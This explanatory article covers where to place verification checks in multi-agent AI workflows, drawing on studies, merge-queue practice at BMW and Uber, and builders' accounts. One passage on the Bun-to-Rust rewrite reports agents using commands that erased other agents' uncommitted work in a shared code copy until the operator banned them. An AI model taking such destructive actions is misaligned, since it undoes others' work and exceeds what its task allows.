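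The types of error are more useful for deciding what to check. Independent agents failed to use necessary earlier information at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% when an orchestrator combined their work. The rate of logical contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%, but numerical errors that build up through rounding or unit conversion fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. This suggests that an orchestrator is better at finding omissions and contradictions than wrong calculations. A program could check the calculations on each page.

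Results varied more by task than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, the centralised arrangement succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. Different agents could study regulation, company filings and operations in parallel, much like the subagents for the bus report. On a planning task in the game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the last, the centralised arrangement succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a single agent.

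Even on financial analysis, the independent arrangement outperformed a single agent by about 57%, compared with 81% for the centralised one. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require an orchestrator's checks. The rest can't be attributed to checking alone, because the orchestrator also divided the work and directed several rounds of it.

### What more agents cost

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared a single agent with six multi-agent workflow designs, all using GPT-4.1. They measured accuracy and token use on the same 3,302 tasks, which each design attempted three times.

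Only one of the six, EvoAgent, was more accurate overall than the single agent. EvoAgent, which automatically adapts its agents' instructions, was right 79.7% of the time and used 30,000 tokens per task. The single agent was right 76.7% of the time and used 23,700. EvoAgent used about 207,000 more tokens for each additional correct answer, compared with the single agent's average of about 31,000 tokens per correct answer. Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as with any other check.

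ChatEval, a design in which agents discuss their answers, used 103,000 tokens per task and was right only 74.9% of the time. Discussion raised its score for following detailed instructions from 63.1% to 85.3%, but lowered its score on 30 competition mathematics problems from 48.9% to 4.4%. An operator who looked only at average accuracy would miss both effects.

In one run of ChatEval on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first answer of an agent called the Math Expert with the final answer. Among the 371 problems with a readable first answer, the answer changed from right to wrong on 36 and from wrong to right on 6. In one case, the final output left out a correct answer that was still in agents' responses.

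A check of the first answer would have correctly accepted those 36. The errors arose afterwards, so only a later check could have found them. A simple safeguard is to compare the final answer with the earlier ones and have the agent that wrote it explain any change.

The best design can also change with the task and the model. A workflow called Jarvis resembles the bus workflow, with a controller that plans subtasks, has them carried out and writes a combined response. On 165 questions that require searching and reading files, Jarvis answered 46.7% correctly, compared with 37.6% for the single agent. But with the smaller model Qwen3-32B, Jarvis answered 26.1% correctly and the single agent 30.9%. Both comparisons come from single runs.

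### The missing comparison

None of these five studies compares pre-merge checks alone with an end check alone at the same budget. They vary other parts of the workflow, or several parts at once:

| Study | What it compared | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ro and colleagues | Checks at vulnerable nodes, random nodes and evenly spaced nodes | Whether checking every branch works better than checking the final node |
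| Xu and colleagues | Checks on every subtask and no checks | How much of the gain came from the check on the last subtask |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Workflows with and without an orchestrator | How much of the difference came from the orchestrator's checks |
| Fu and colleagues | Complete workflows and a single agent | How the accuracy of each workflow would change with checks in other places |
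| Xie and colleagues | Different graphs, starting points for an error and ways of screening messages | Whether screening the branches does more good than an end check at the same budget |

The first study comes closest to comparing an end check with checks on every branch. When only one check is allowed, its rule amounts to checking at the end, and the alternative is checking at a random node. But one random check leaves most branches unchecked, so it is a weak substitute for checking them all.

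These results may also not hold for newer models. The 2026 comparison of complete workflows relies mainly on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the fault-injection study used a much smaller one. Newer models may make fewer errors, which would weaken the case for checking every branch, but their errors may also be harder to notice in a finished report, which would strengthen it.

### A trial that would answer the question

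A direct trial needs tasks in which several branches supply different parts of one result. Each part and the whole must have a known correct answer. Software is a good place to start, because researchers can write hidden tests for each feature and for the combined program. A second set of tasks should use written reports, where errors are harder to detect automatically.

For each task, the researchers would generate the branch outputs once and give identical copies to five versions of the workflow:

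1. **No checks.** The workflow spends the whole budget on better work by the subagents and the writer.
2. **Pre-merge checks only.** A verifier examines each branch, and the orchestrator replaces the outputs that fail.
3. **End check with a full restart.** A failure sends every branch back to work.
4. **End check that traces faults.** The verifier receives all the branch outputs and names the ones to replace.
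5. **Both kinds of check.** The workflow divides the budget between them.

The version without checks is necessary because money spent on verification could have paid for a stronger subagent. Comparing the two versions of the end check separates the value of detecting a failure from the value of locating it. In the cost model with perfect checks, this difference alone moved the break-even error rate for pre-merge checks from 2.7% to about 36%.

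The budget must include retries, repeated merges and the effects of false alarms. In the example with fallible checks, page checks cost 74 cents per accepted report and an end check costs 92 cents. With equal budgets, the workflow with page checks could use the remaining 18 cents for a second verifier of a different kind. A comparison that gave each workflow the same number of checks would not show this advantage.

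The researchers should let errors arise naturally, because injected errors may be easier to find. They should use current models, with verifiers from a different model family than the subagents. They should also repeat the trial with two, five and ten branches, and with merges that take little compute and merges that take a lot, because the cost model predicts that the best place to check depends on both.

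For every error, the record should show where it arose, which checks could have detected it and which did. The overall success rate would apply only to the workflows in the trial. Separate detection rates for page errors, contradictions and writer's errors would let an operator estimate the best plan for a workflow with a different mix of these errors.

The better an end check detects errors from the branches, the larger the trial must be. In the earlier example, page checks left errors in 11% of accepted reports and an end check in 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 4,100 accepted reports for each version. If the merge hides so much that the end check leaves errors in 27%, about 90 for each version would be enough. Using the same branch outputs in every version should reduce both numbers, because differences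 in task difficulty would largely cancel out.

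## How much delay do checks add, and can work continue while they run?

Checks on separate branches can run at the same time, so they add less delay than they would if run one after another. An orchestrator can reduce the delay further by starting the merge before the last check finishes. If that check fails, the orchestrator has to discard the merge, which only works if no agent has acted on the merged result.

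### A merge waits for its slowest branch

A workflow takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, though every step adds to its monetary cost. A check on any other branch adds no delay if it fits into time that branch would have spent waiting.

Suppose three subagents finish their pages after 10, 12 and 20 minutes, and the merge takes 3 minutes. Without checks, the merge starts at minute 20 and the report is ready at minute 23. If each check takes 4 minutes, pre-merge checks finish at minutes 14, 16 and 24, so the merge starts at minute 24. The three checks take 12 minutes of work but delay the report by only 4. A 4-minute check after the merge also delays the report by 4 minutes, because no other work is left to do while it runs.

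Now suppose the slowest page is wrong. A pre-merge check rejects it at minute 24, the subagent rewrites it by minute 44, and the page passes its second check at minute 48. The report is ready at minute 51, or minute 55 if it also has an end check. With only an end check, the writer merges the wrong page and the verifier rejects the report at minute 27. The new page arrives at minute 47, and the report passes at minute 54.

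Checking the slow page early therefore delays the report by a minute when both versions have an end check. It avoids 7 minutes of wasted merging and end checking, but the page has to go through two 4-minute checks. If the merge took longer than 4 minutes, the early check would save time.

The next table shows when the report passes its end check if at most one page is wrong. It assumes that the checks are always correct, and that rewriting a page fixes it and takes as long as writing the original.

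| Wrong page | Check all pages and the report | Check the report only, and trace the fault | Check the report only, and restart everything | Check the two faster pages and the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 min | 27 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 10-minute page | 35 min | 44 min | 54 min | 35 min |
| 12-minute page | 39 min | 46 min | 54 min | 39 min |
| 20-minute page | 55 min | 54 min | 54 min | 54 min |

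The subagents work at the same time, so when the slowest page is wrong, restarting everything takes no longer than rewriting that page alone. Finding which page is wrong still saves money, but it saves time only when the wrong page is a faster one.

Checking only the two faster pages before the merge is at least as quick as the other plans in every row. Their checks finish before the slowest page arrives, and finding an error at minute 14 or 16 lets the subagent start the rewrite sooner. False alarms reduce this advantage. If a verifier rejects a correct 10-minute page, the rewrite and second check end at minute 28, which delays the merge by 8 minutes.

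These times assume that a verifier is free whenever a page arrives. A single human reviewer would also finish at minute 24 here, because the pages arrive at different times. But if twenty pages all arrived at minute 20, one reviewer would not finish until minute 100.

### Starting the merge before the check finishes

*Speculative execution* means starting work that depends on a result before that result is certain. In Sherlock, Ro and colleagues use it to hide the time that verifiers take:

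1. When a node finishes, its verifier starts in the background, and the nodes that need its output start at once.
2. If the verifier leaves the output unchanged, the system keeps the later work.
3. If the verifier changes the output substantially, the system discards everything that depended on the old version. This is a *rollback*.
4. The later nodes run again with the corrected output.

In the three-page example, the writer could start merging at minute 20, while the verifier reads the slowest page. The draft is ready at minute 23, and its end check can begin immediately. If everything passes, the report is ready at minute 27 instead of 31, with all three pages and the report still checked. If the slowest page fails at minute 24, the system discards the draft. If the second merge also starts early, the report is ready at minute 51 instead of 55.

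Continuing work while checks run works best when verifiers rarely change the outputs. Ro and colleagues call the share of outputs that a verifier leaves unchanged the *match rate*. It was commonly above 60% to 80% for instructions, code and mathematics, but only 10% to 13% for some verifiers on tasks that use tools. A verifier that misses most errors also changes very little, so a high match rate does not mean that the outputs are right.

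If m is the match rate of a node, the expected waste from working ahead is

(1 − m) × (cost of the later nodes that start early, including their checks)

Sherlock limits this waste by starting only the later nodes that should finish before the verifier. The operator can also cap the expected waste.

In the earlier example with fallible checks, a verifier accepted 875 of 1,000 pages, so m is 0.875. The merge costs 5 cents and the end check costs 4 cents, so the expected waste is 0.125 × 9 ≈ 1.1 cents to save 4 minutes.

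The formula covers one unchecked output, but a merge may have several. In the three-page example, only the slowest page is still unchecked at minute 20. If five pages arrived together, the verifiers would accept all five in 0.875⁵ ≈ 51% of runs. The orchestrator would throw away the merge in the other 49%, so the expected waste would rise to 4.4 cents. Working ahead is more wasteful at a merge with many inputs, unless the branches finish at different times.

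Ro and colleagues compared Sherlock with the same workflows when each step waited for the previous check:

| Test set | Reduction in average time to an unverified result | Reduction in average time to a verified result |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (following instructions) | 51% | 22% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53% | 31% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63% | 49% |

The averages don't show how slow some runs were. On the mathematics problems, the time by which 99% of workflows had delivered a verified result fell by only 5.5%. An operator who promises users a maximum waiting time may therefore gain little.

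### When a rollback is incomplete or impossible

A verifier may rephrase a page without changing its meaning, and a rollback would then waste good work. Sherlock therefore measures how similar the two versions are to determine whether to roll back. For instructions and tool use, it uses ROUGE-L, which measures the sequence of words that two texts share. ROUGE-L ranked equivalent answers above different ones about 85% of the time. For code and mathematics, all the measures that Ro and colleagues tried were close to chance, so Sherlock always rolls back.

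Comparing versions by word similarity would be risky for the bus report. If a verifier corrects the winter range from 280 km to 180 km, almost every word stays the same, so the system might treat the two versions as equivalent and leave the wrong range in the report. Comparing the figures separately would avoid this.

A rollback discards outputs, but it cannot reverse an agent's actions outside the workflow, such as emailing the report. In the example with fallible checks, verifiers reject a wrong page in 8% of runs. If correcting an emailed report costs $50, sending it before the check finishes costs $4 on average and saves a few minutes. The orchestrator can let agents read and draft early but hold back emails, payments and deletions until the checks pass.

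Agents that share files can also destroy one another's work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust. About two minutes into the main run, agents began using commands that set aside or erase uncommitted changes in the shared copy of the code, so one agent's cleanup could remove another's unfinished work. Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents among four separate copies.

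### Merge queues

Software companies faced a similar timing problem before they used agents. When developers work on the same program at the same time, two changes that each pass their tests alone can fail together. A *merge queue* prevents this by testing each change together with those ahead of it before adding it to the shared code.

Testing one change at a time can be far too slow. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (Jungwirth, Gruber and Fraser, 2025) describes the queue for BMW's driving software, where a test takes 60 minutes on average. If BMW tested changes one at a time, it could merge 24 a day, but developers submit about 400.

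BMW therefore tests changes speculatively. While the first change is being tested, the queue tests the second on top of it, the third on top of both, and so on. If one fails, the queue removes it and restarts the tests for every change stacked on it.

Long stacks save more time when every change passes but lose more when one fails. In 15 working days of BMW data, 506 of 7,727 changes (6.5%) failed. If failures were independent, a stack of 7 changes would pass completely 62% of the time, and a stack of 25 only 18%. BMW's queue therefore halves the stack length after a failure and adds one place after each success, keeping it between 7 and 25. Jungwirth and colleagues also trained a model to predict failures, so the queue could postpone risky changes until night, when a restart delays fewer people.

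Uber's queue can also prepare for failures by testing the second change both with and without the first, so that a result is ready either way. This takes seven tests for three conflicting changes and 2ⁿ − 1 for n changes. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the queue aborted an estimated 40% to 65% of its builds (test runs) early.

Uber then set a probability threshold so that the queue could skip tests whose results were unlikely to be needed. If the first change passes 90% of the time, the test of the second change with the first included has a 90% chance of being needed. The test without the first has only a 10% chance, so the queue can skip it. Uber also let small changes overtake slow ones when the order made no difference. In the three main repositories, builds per change fell from 3.4–5.4 to 1.9–2.6. The 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 37% on average.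 These figures compare the weeks before and after the update, so other changes at Uber may have contributed.

The comparison with agents works best when each branch is useful by itself. A merge queue can drop a faulty change and merge the others, but the bus report can't be finished until the faulty page is replaced.

### Testing in batches

A queue can save tests by combining several changes and testing them once. If the batch passes, it merges them all. If the batch fails, it tests each change separately to find the faulty one. When a share q of changes are faulty, independently of one another, a batch of k needs an average of

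1/k + 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

tests per change. At BMW's failure rate, batches of four or five need about 0.49 tests per change, roughly half as many as separate testing. At a failure rate of 1%, batches of ten need about 0.20. Above about 31%, no batch size saves any tests.

Batching reduces the number of tests but can delay good changes. A change in a faulty batch needs two rounds of tests, which takes about two hours at BMW. If a batch fails because two changes clash, retesting each change separately won't find the cause, since each passes by itself, and the queue then has to test combinations.

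In the cost model for the bus report, the pages are checked only if an end check fails. This is also a form of batch testing, except that the end check covers the writer's work as well as the pages.

### Where builders of agent systems put their checks

Several builders have described where they place checks in their own working products and the practical problems they met. None of them ran the same project with the checks in different places, so their accounts can't establish that a choice improved the results.

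**Research reports.** Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system much like the bus workflow. A lead agent usually starts three to five subagents at once, which search for different parts of the answer and assess their own results. The lead agent then combines the findings and decides whether more research is needed. At the end, a separate agent adds citations by matching the report's claims to their sources, which also partly serves as an end check.

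In Anthropic's system, the lead agent waits for every subagent in a group, so one slow search can delay the whole report. Anthropic considered letting the lead agent continue sooner but expected this to make it harder to coordinate results and keep errors from spreading. After a technical failure, the system resumes from where the agent stopped instead of starting again.

**Building a browser.** Cursor, which makes programming software, had hundreds of agents write a web browser together. Lin reports in the early 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor first used an *integrator*, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts before merging. Cursor removed the integrator because it caused more delays than it solved problems, and the subagents could already resolve conflicts themselves.

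Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the arrangement as "hundreds of workers and one gate". The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, which would have given a single integrator about 3.6 seconds for each.

Cursor also tried requiring completely correct code before every commit. A single typo could then stop the whole system because many agents abandoned their own tasks to try to fix it. Lin found that agents made faster progress when they could commit code with small errors for others to fix later. The number of errors stayed low and roughly constant. For a release, Lin suggests that an agent regularly copy the code and repair the copy in a final pass.

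This policy relies on later agents finding and fixing errors. It would be riskier for the bus report, where the writer sees each page once and may not recognise a wrong range. The account also measures speed better than quality. Lin expected the browser to be imperfect and did not intend it for outside use. Cursor also switched to newer models during the project, which could explain some of the improvement.

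Sumner translated 535,496 lines of Bun's code in 11 days, with about 64 agents working at a time. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections before the commit. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of one of Anthropic's models.

The agents postponed slower checks. They translated every file before running the *compiler*, which turns code into a working program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Despite two reviews of every line, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became a list of tasks that agents could work on in parallel. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours.

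The full test suite ran last. Within two days of its first run on the company's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms. Users and developers still found 19 faults later that the old version did not have, and the team has since fixed them.

*How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (2026) compares Sumner's translation with another led by Mike Krieger. Krieger's agents ran the compiler after every piece of work because it took only seconds. Sumner's compiler took minutes, so running it each time would have held up every agent. For the final tests, Anthropic recommends having a single program collect the agents' corrections, rebuild the software once and rerun only the affected tests.

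BMW also runs fast, reliable tests before a change enters the merge queue, and leaves slow tests and tests that fail at random until after the merge. An error that only the later tests can detect may therefore stay in the shared code for a while, but developers can still remove it.
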